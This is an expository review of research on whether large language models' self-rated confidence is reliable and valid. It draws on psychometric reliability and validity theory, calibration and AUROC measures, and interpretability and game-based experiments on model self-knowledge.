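# Reliability and Validity When Language Models Rate Their Own Knowledge

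## Self-ratings, reliability and validity

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will rate its own knowledge when a user asks it to. This self-rating may be a probability, such as an 85 percent chance that its answer is right, a label such as "fairly confident", or a decision to pass on the question. Users rely on self-ratings to decide which answers to check. Developers build them into automated systems, where a low rating can make the system stop or ask a human before it acts.

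When a language model is asked to rate its own knowledge again, it often gives the same rating or nearly the same. This consistency doesn't prove that the rating reflects something the model knows about itself. The model may stay close to a number already in the conversation, an effect psychologists call anchoring, or it may give nearly the same number to everything. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires, and they distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or asks in an equivalent way. Validity is how far it reflects what people take it to measure, which for a self-rating is the model's own knowledge.

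Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and rates its confidence in every answer at 70 percent. If it gives the same ratings when asked again, the two sets agree perfectly. The ratings are also perfectly calibrated, because the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. But nobody can use them to find the 30 wrong answers, because every answer has the same rating. Their AUROC, the usual measure of how well ratings sort right answers from wrong ones, is 0.5, which is what random ratings would get on average.

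Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use nearly this example to explain that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and doesn't show which of them are right. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls the case "degenerate" calibration and gives a similar example from numerical prediction, where a forecaster who always predicts the average with an enormous margin of error will always cover the truth but provide no useful information. A model that rates every answer at 95 instead of 70 would be worse calibrated but no worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

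### The forms a self-rating takes

The simplest self-rating is a number from 0 to 100. In a typical example, from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the model answers a multiple-choice question and the user then asks, on a scale from 0% to 100%, "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" The study examines the probability the model assigns to each of the 101 possible replies, rather than the single number a user would see.

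Verbal labels serve the same purpose but are coarser. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) used five, from certain to no idea.

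A model can express confidence by making a bet instead of describing how confident it is. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a model answers an item and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. Stakes of different sizes can give more information than a yes or no. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let three models bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency. The models won 168 of their 170 bets of 40,000 or more, but only 74 percent of their bets of 1,000 or less. These results show that a stake can express confidence, but they do not show that a model can rate itself, because the bets were on whether other models would answer correctly.

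In the answer-or-pass form, the model only decides whether to attempt the question. Ghosh and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one, and gave nothing for a pass. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. A pass therefore amounts to a rating below 67 percent, provided the model tries to maximize its expected score. Other tests don't tell the model how large the penalty is. The instructions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, say only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Two models with the same confidence may then pass at different rates because they require different levels of confidence before answering.

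Finally, a model can rate its knowledge of a whole topic. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 exam subjects and compared the estimates with the measured accuracy. Their main score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. As with the constant 70, giving the same estimate for every subject scores well whenever the true accuracies lie near that estimate. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, guessing 50 percent for every subject scored 0.740, while the model's own estimates scored 0.670. The models' estimates beat the flat guess in 14 of the 18 cases, but Yin and colleagues rightly put little weight on this. They also report separately how far a model misjudges its overall level and how far it misjudges the differences between subjects, since only the second measure shows whether it can tell its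 strong subjects from its weak ones.

### "My answer is right" and "I know this subject"

In some of these forms the model rates an answer, and in others it rates its knowledge. Whether an answer is correct doesn't always reflect what the model knows, because it can guess correctly about something it knows nothing about or make a mistake in a field it has mastered.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions that nobody could know the answer to. Models treated their answers to these as guesses and defaulted to a rating of 25 percent, although they were right far more often than that. The rating was fair as a statement about knowledge but too low as an estimate of the chance that the answer was right.

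*AwarenessBench* (2026) tries to assess knowledge directly by asking a model to say yes or no to whether it has what it needs to answer an expert-level question. It keeps this judgement separate from any rating of a finished answer, so that work on the answer cannot influence it. But it counts a "yes" as accurate when the model answers correctly and a "no" as accurate when it fails, so a model that lacks the knowledge and says "no" is marked wrong if it guesses correctly. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) similarly separates judgements made before an attempt from those made after it. Later judgements have more to go on because the model can inspect its answer.

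*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) points out that a model may have a good idea of how much it knows about a topic without understanding the topic. Researchers usually measure both by accuracy on test questions, because they can score it, but a close match between a model's topic rating and its accuracy does not show which of the two the rating reflects.

### Reliability

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms of reliability, all of which apply to self-ratings.

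Repeat reliability, which psychologists call test–retest reliability, is the extent to which a question asked again in the same words gets the same rating. High repeat reliability can be easy to get from a language model. Models choose each word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so repeated ratings agree almost perfectly, as Lin notes, and they would do so whatever the ratings meant.

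Parallel-forms reliability is the degree to which equivalent wordings, such as "how sure are you?" and "what is the probability that you are right?", produce the same result. This is a harder test for language models than for people, because small changes in punctuation or layout can alter a model's replies.

Internal consistency is the degree to which a model gives compatible answers to several items that target the same thing. If a model puts the chance that its answer is right at 70 percent, it should put the chance that the answer is wrong at 30 percent. A model that always replies 70 can fail this test, because giving 70 for both questions is a contradiction. Lin reports the same failure on personality questionnaires, where models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

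The word "reliability" can mislead people who read across fields. Forecasters use it to mean calibration error, as do Ghosh and colleagues. A forecaster may therefore call ratings reliable because they match the success rate, whereas a psychologist would want to know whether repeated ratings agree.

### Validity

The modern idea of validity grew out of an American Psychological Association committee's work in the 1950s on what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. An employer can check a test meant to predict job performance by comparing scores with performance, but no outside measure serves as a definitive standard for anxiety or hostility. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that in such cases investigators predict what the quality should and should not be associated with, then test each prediction. They called the postulated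 quality a construct. Construct validity is the support that accumulates for a particular interpretation of the scores.

Their own example shows why one correlation is not enough to establish what a test measures. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations matter. The test might measure academic ambition instead, in which case the correlation should be different when the threat is to the students' money.

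Self-ratings fall on both sides of this distinction. Anyone can check them against a proper criterion, which is whether the answers are right. But the claim that they reflect *the model's own knowledge* is about a construct. A model's ratings could predict its errors without any access to what it, in particular, knows. If it gave low ratings to questions that look hard, it would often be right, because questions that are hard for everyone are usually hard for the model too.

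Cronbach and Meehl also warned against treating stability as good in itself. They wrote that whether a high degree of stability is "encouraging or discouraging" depends on the theory of the thing measured. For self-ratings, the theory is fairly clear. A rating should stay the same while the model's knowledge does and change when that knowledge changes. A rating that stays the same in both cases is useless, even though its repeat reliability is perfect.

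Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. They defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible. Agreement between methods as different as possible is evidence of validity. They treated the two as regions on a continuum. Agreement between the ratings from two percentage prompts that differ by a comma mostly reflects reliability, while agreement between a percentage rating and the model's decision to pass is better evidence of validity.

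Agreement between different measures of the same thing is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also wanted discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure does not correlate too closely with something it should differ from. Their classic example of a failure was a test of social intelligence that was hard to distinguish from ordinary mental ability. They called differences in scores that come from the way of asking "method variance." For instance, teachers who rate other teachers tend to let one good impression influence every rating. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for separating the effects of the method from those of the trait being measured, matters most when researchers compare several ways of asking a model.

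### Why reliability sets a ceiling

Reliability does limit validity, in one direction. Think of each score as a true value plus random error, where the errors on one measure have nothing to do with the true values or with the errors on the other. The errors widen the spread of both measures without making them move together any more than they did. A correlation is that shared movement divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula, where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures:

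r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation can be at most √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Lin works through a case where one measure has a reliability of 0.40 and the yardstick is perfectly reliable, which limits the observed correlation to √0.40, or about 0.63. If the yardstick's reliability is also 0.40, the limit falls to 0.40. The yardstick can be unreliable with language models because a model that samples its words may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, which makes a single right-or-wrong mark a noisy record of what it knows.

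If the true correlation is zero, the observed one is zero at any level of reliability. Campbell and Fiske reprint figures from the 1930s in which children's ratings of one another were quite repeatable but correlated only weakly with another measure of the same trait. Schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, and the researchers also tried to measure courtesy with a word-association test. The reliabilities were 0.82 and 0.28, so the correlation could have been as high as 0.48, but it was 0.13. For honesty, the maximum was 0.55 and the actual correlation was 0.12.

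Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It shows the same maximum reading every time, but that reading is a poor measure of the water's temperature.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that errors are independent. When a model gives two ratings in one conversation, the later rating may copy the earlier one, including its error. The two can then agree more closely than the formula allows, but the extra agreement is not evidence that the ratings are reliable or valid. Test–retest reliability also reflects only random error, as Lin stresses, so a model that always rates itself 20 points too high can still get a perfect reliability score.

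### Repeat variance and between-question variance

Reliability has a more exact definition, and it is the one that exposes the constant 70. It needs two quantities. Repeat variance is the spread of a model's ratings when it rates the same question several times. Between-question variance is the spread of the average ratings from one question to another. Reliability is then a ratio:

reliability = between-question variance ÷ (between-question variance + repeat variance)

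Psychologists know this as the intraclass correlation and normally apply it to people. With self-ratings, questions take the place of people. (An average over only a few repeats still contains some repeat noise, so a careful analyst subtracts that share before computing the ratio.)

The ratio can be low because ratings vary from one asking to the next, or because the questions receive nearly the same rating. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, stress the second reason, which is neglected. With the same amount of error, reliability falls as the things measured become more alike. Suppose a model's repeated ratings of a question have a standard deviation of 5 points. If its average ratings differ between questions with a standard deviation of 15, reliability is 225 ÷ 250, or 0.90. If that standard deviation is only 2, reliability is 4 ÷ 29, or 0.14, even though the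 repeats vary no more than before. A fall in repeat variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread between questions.

Hedge and colleagues traced much confusion in psychology to this point. Experimenters call an effect reliable when nearly everyone shows it, so they prefer people to respond alike. Researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable when it ranks people the same way each time, which it can't do if people barely differ. Hedge and colleagues admit that they had not noticed the conflict themselves.

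For the constant 70, both variances are zero, so the ratio is undefined. If the ratings instead vary at random among 69, 70 and 71, the ratio is zero. Percentage agreement is still 100 percent for the constant ratings, and also for the varying ones if ratings within 5 points of each other count as agreeing.

People who study agreement between human raters know the problem well. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), part of the documentation for the agreement calculator ReCal, gives the example of two coders who both mark every item "1". Scott's pi, a coefficient that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is then (1 − 1) ÷ (1 − 1), which is undefined. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters scored extracts from medical records. On five items they all gave identical ratings throughout, so the researchers could not compute a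 chance-corrected coefficient for those items. On another item, agreement was 97 percent and the coefficient was 0.027.

*Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* (2026), a medical imaging study whose readers gave almost every scan the same score, used percentage agreement as its main result and described the intraclass correlation as misleading for such data. That is sensible for measuring how often readers make the same judgement. But a study of self-ratings needs to test whether they distinguish what a model knows from what it doesn't, so its reliability figure should reveal a lack of variation.

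### Calibration error and AUROC

Calibration error compares ratings with results. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by their rating, for example 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20, and so on. In each bin it takes the gap between the average rating and the share of answers that are right, and it then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average rating in bin|

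A constant rating of 70 puts every answer in a single bin, where the average rating and the share of right answers are both 0.70, so the calibration error is zero.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means every right answer is rated higher than every wrong one. In the constant case, all 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

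A second model also gets 70 of 100 questions right. It rates 60 answers at 90 percent, and 54 of these are right. It rates the other 40 at 40 percent, and 16 of these are right. Its calibration error is also zero, but the right answer has the higher rating in 1,296 of the 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and another 708 pairs are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. The two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only the second model's ratings help a user tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

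The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It does distinguish the constant ratings, which score 0.21, from the others, which score 0.15. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence, reports all three measures for this reason.

Ghosh and colleagues found something close to the constant case in real data. They gave 842 questions to small Qwen2.5 models, which got 28 percent of them right, and compared ratings from verbal labels with sampling agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. The label ratings had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), which measures how much the success rate differs between answers with different ratings. The label ratings stayed close to the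 overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, they never rose above 50 percent, even after the researchers converted them into calibrated probabilities.

Calibration error also depends on the number of bins. In the same study, a third signal, from a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input), had an error of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. A small difference in calibration error between two methods is therefore not convincing unless it persists when the number of bins changes.

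AUROC has the opposite weakness. It uses only the order of the ratings, so a model that gives 100 to every right answer and 99 to every wrong one scores a perfect 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider it less useful than calibration for people who deploy models. But AUROC matters more for judging whether ratings track knowledge, because relabelling can correct ratings that are in the right order but too high, while it can't separate answers that were all rated 70. Even a high AUROC doesn't show that the order comes from self-knowledge, since the general difficulty of the questions can also produce it.

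### Four views

Researchers disagree about what self-ratings reflect, but most hold one of four views. The most favourable is that ratings track what the model knows. The title of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* goes further, claiming that confidence also affects what the model does. A second view is that the ratings are mostly a fixed response, as Cacioli (2026) found in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, where all seven small instruction-tuned models failed a validity screen on their 0-to-100 ratings. A third is that ratings vary because of the question rather than the model. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) supports this view, finding that models' reports of which names they know better follow general fame rather than their own record. The fourth, which underlies methods such as *CALIBER*, is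 that training can make self-ratings valid even where a model's untrained ratings are not.

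## The case that self-ratings track what a model knows

The most favourable view of self-ratings is that models have usable information about whether their answers are right, and that their ratings draw on it, though imperfectly. The best evidence for this comes less from the ratings themselves than from experiments on models' internal activity and from games in which a model has to act on its confidence.

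### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provided much of the early evidence. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Nearly all their experiments used models trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns them into chatbots.

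The researchers first measured P(True), the probability a model gives that its own proposed answer is true. The model answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it gave to (A). They did this for trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths word problems and short computer programs.

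The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when their P(True) was above 50 percent than they were overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than it helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short.

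P(True) is not quite a measure of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues point out that whether an answer is correct is a fact about the world, even if the model wrote the answer, and that a model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly, made from the question alone before it gives any answer. To train it, the researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the fraction of correct answers as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model until this output came close to the targets. Researchers read P(IK) from this output, and users would not see it in a reply. The researchers also tried training the model to state a percentage, but early experiments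 brought no major gains.

The largest model's P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions. Other kinds of question were a harder test. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
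| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance on every other task, but its calibration was often poor. On story completion it was low for every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50 percent. Training on four tasks fixed most of the calibration problem. On the maths word problems, which were still left out of training, the broader training improved calibration but changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, which suggests that it reflected more than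 a memory of which trivia topics are hard.

### How a model arrives at a stated rating

A model might hold information about its own accuracy but not use it when a user asks how sure it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined what happens inside a model when it gives a rating. The paper compared two explanations. A model might work out its rating only when asked, by looking back over the question and answer, or it might assess the answer while producing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

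The main model tested was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which answered 77.4 percent of a large set of trivia questions correctly. Its prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then gave its label.

The line break matters because a language model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) can depend only on the text up to that point. At the line break after the answer, no mention of confidence has appeared yet. If an assessment of the answer is already present there, the model did not make it up in response to the request for a confidence rating.

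The researchers first changed the model's activity directly, a technique known as steering. They took the difference between its typical activity on high-rated and low-rated answers, then added or subtracted that difference while the model rated other answers. Steering at the line break pushed ratings up or down, and it worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 layers, which process the text in sequence. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. At the final colon, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35, which fits the idea that the model stores information at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

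Next they took answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the activity for the answer's tokens with an average, so that the model could no longer judge the answer. Ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none. Then they left the answer's activity intact and replaced only the line break's activity with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

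The activity at the line break seems to carry confidence itself, rather than only the content of the answer for the model to judge later. The researchers replaced this activity in one question with activity from another. When a question with a high rating received activity from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse replacement raised low ratings. Swaps between questions with similar ratings did not produce these shifts.

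Finally, they cut the connections that let one token draw on another. Stopping the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than stopping it from drawing on an irrelevant token. This is strong evidence against the model making up a rating when asked for one. Stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21 percent of ratings with a very short prompt, but made no difference with the full prompt, probably because the information had also spread to the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. These effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant route to a rating, not the only one.

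In the simplest case, the stored signal would contain only the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote the answer, and a rating would reflect how fluently the answer came out. Six summaries of these probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variance in ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38 percent. The signal clearly contains more than fluency, but explaining variance in the ratings does not show that they track whether answers are right. The extra content did not make the ratings better at finding errors, since they had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

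The main findings held for 0-to-100 ratings, for mathematics and general exam questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Results were more mixed for Magistral Small 24B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Transplants at the line break still worked, but averaging out the activity there did not disrupt the ratings, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information. The researchers did not test whether small changes of wording, or an instruction to sound confident, would alter the stored signal or only how the model expresses it.

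These experiments also do not show that the stored signal depends on the answer being the model's own. The researchers pasted the model's earlier answer into the prompt, arguing that the activity at the line break is the same as if the model had just written it. If they are right, the signal is an assessment of the answer in the text.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing a link with knowledge. Activity at the same point in the text predicted whether a model would detect its errors, even after accounting for stated confidence. It also predicted which errors the model could correct, while stated confidence and token probability did not. A model can hardly correct an error unless it has the right answer available, so this part of the signal seems to reflect what the model knows and not just how plausible its answer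 looks.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

If models have information about their own accuracy, it should affect their behavior as well as their ratings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and was later given them again with the option to decline, which it did for 56.6 percent of them. Its first-round confidence, measured by the probability of the chosen option, predicted these decisions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did.

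That comparison isn't decisive, because it measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs, which can't separate what GPT-4o knows from how hard a question is for every model. GPT-4o was also not very selective about which questions it declined. Passing on more than half of them raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent.

The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5 percent of questions when researchers pushed its activity towards low confidence and 7.0 percent when they pushed it towards high confidence. They found this direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions where that preference was weak. The direction therefore included some inclination to decline, so part of the effect is unsurprising. Their analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to changes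 in confidence and a quarter to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

In all four models the study examined, stated confidence also helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, beyond what token probability predicted, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-ratings because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can produce convincing statements about its own mind without drawing on its internal states. The study instead borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail. Ackerman presented results from 17 models at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning.

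In the Delegate Game, a model has a fictional teammate. It first sees 50 questions, with its own answers and a record of which ones the teammate got right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. A model that can sense its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, which covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, so its decisions could be compared with its earlier results.

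A model could also do well by delegating any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the topic, the length of the question, the proportion of characters that weren't letters and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still kept more of the questions they had earlier got right, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation (the correlation left after these controls) was 0.3, which explains about 9 percent of the remaining variance. Earlier correctness is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. When Ackerman instead used the spread of the model's initial probabilities over the answer options, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, and the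 most recent in the study dated from August 2025, so current models may do better still.

In most cases this information did not help the team. A model that uses its confidence well should raise the team's score above what either member would get alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Some models were too reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, so models delegated the kinds of question they were good at. Several, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers, on which they did better than average.

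Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were, and the answers are the most important result for self-ratings. Compared with the delegation decisions, the stated ratings mostly followed a question's surface features more closely and the models' initial uncertainty less closely. The game is therefore good evidence that models have some access to their own confidence, but weaker evidence that a stated percentage conveys it.

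### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and a message that its answer was wrong, but not the answer itself. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. A change of wording alone can alter a model's answer, so Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral version, in which the model was told that its answer had been lost and that it should choose again.

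Many models changed their answers more often after the message that they were wrong, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have made. Some may have changed their answers more often without anticipating anything, by picking at random, picking an option they considered implausible, or making their choices noisier. Ackerman tested these explanations on the models whose token probabilities were available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in a way that none of these explanations could account for on both sets of questions.

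*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer, it switched to the option it had originally considered second most likely 43.5 percent of the time on science questions and 73.1 percent on factual ones. Picking at random from the three remaining options would give 33 percent.

In every model, less certain answers were more likely to change. This fits poorly with self-knowledge, because a model that can anticipate its first answer should find this easiest when it was sure of that answer. Success in this game also didn't correlate with success in the Delegate Game, which suggests that anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence in it are separate abilities.

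### Recalling as much as there is to recall

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* tests whether a model can tell how much it knows about a topic. The researchers invented thousands of diarists and gave each one between one and eight short diary entries. They trained small models on the entries, each as a separate document, and on examples of the task, which was to recall all of a diarist's entries in order. They then tested the models on diarists whose entries the models had seen but had never had to list in full. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes.

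A model that remembered every entry but stopped after a random number of them would score about 12.5 percent, because diarists were equally likely to have any number of entries from one to eight. With 32,000 diarists, the smallest Flan-T5 model scored 13.1 percent, while OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, scored 91.9 percent. In general, small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, and larger ones learned to stop after the right number. Models did no worse on diarists with eight entries than on those with one.

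This test has an advantage over most others because an invented name gives no clue to how many entries its owner wrote. A trivia question, by contrast, can look hard. Here a model can get the number right only by drawing on what it learned about that person.

This is very different from a self-rating, though, because none of the models stated how much it knew. They might have stopped correctly without any sense of the total. When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, the models went on to the third and fourth, which suggests that they may follow a chain of entries until it ends. The models also had thousands of examples of the task to learn from, and the researchers caution that success with these diaries doesn't mean a model can judge its knowledge of other topics.

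### A signal that ratings only partly express

Supporters of this view concede that a model's ratings can be much less accurate than the information available to it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, calls this a "readout failure". The spread of the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect from a model's internal activity that it was working from corrupted input, but its stated confidence did not reflect this and worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible.

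If supporters can explain every bad rating by saying that the model has good internal information but expresses it poorly, no set of ratings can count as evidence against their view. Researchers can then test the view only where they can measure that information separately.

Later results from the lead researcher of the work on stored confidence complicate the view that self-ratings track what a model knows. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

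A model that declines whenever its rating is low would produce such a gap even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probability explained. In the four models that don't write out their reasoning, the rest of the label ratings still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. The pattern was similar in Gemma 4 31B's activity at the line break, before the model had any instruction to decide. A probe of that activity predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the correctness of the answer with only 0.66.

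On this evidence, a rating reflects something the model computed about its answer, but much of that is how ready the model is to stand by the answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The case is less clear for models that reason at length. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, these models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did.

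### Predicting correctness without self-knowledge

A signal such as P(IK) might only reflect how hard a question is in general, as Kadavath and colleagues noted. To test this, they trained a P(IK) output for each of two models that had the same size and design but had learned from different collections of text. They then looked at the trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because general difficulty can't explain both results.

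Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected what that model in particular knew, but the differences are only 6 or 7 percentage points. Most of P(IK)'s success on trivia probably came from questions that were easy or hard for both models.

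## The case that self-ratings are mostly a fixed response

A model can have information about its own accuracy and still give nearly every answer the same rating. On the second view, many self-ratings are mostly a habit learned in training, where the usual reply to "how confident are you?" is a high round number. The model gives such a number whatever question it has just answered.

### A preference for a few numbers

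Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) had six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 3,136 questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2 and 92.1 percent of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 to 68.4 percent of its answers, and GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave to 42.1 percent. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

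A model can use only a few numbers without giving a fixed response. The model in the earlier example used only 90 and 40, but its ratings still had an AUROC of 0.79. Such ratings are informative if the model tends to give higher numbers to the questions it gets right, and the study's figures conflict on whether models do this.

Dai and Wang report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, including 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they also report that Gemini was right on 79 percent of the answers it rated 100 and on 78 percent of all its answers. If so, a rating of 100, its most common, was almost no help in telling whether an answer was right. About 65 percent of its wrong answers would have had that rating, and no right answer could be rated higher. Even if its other ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the AUROC could not be much above 0.6. At least one of these figures must be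 wrong, so the study is good evidence that ratings cluster but poor evidence of how well the clustered ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Changing the scale

If ratings express a graded judgement, they should change when the scale does. Dai and Wang tested this by raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 and telling the models that 60 now meant no confidence. A model that adapted fully would rate an answer 80 instead of 50, and its ratings would cover the same share of the new scale as of the old one. Instead, the ratings clustered towards the top. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4 percent of the 0-to-100 scale but only 7.2 percent of the 60-to-100 scale. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the share fell from 7.8 to 3.1 percent. Raising the bottom to only 20 made little difference.

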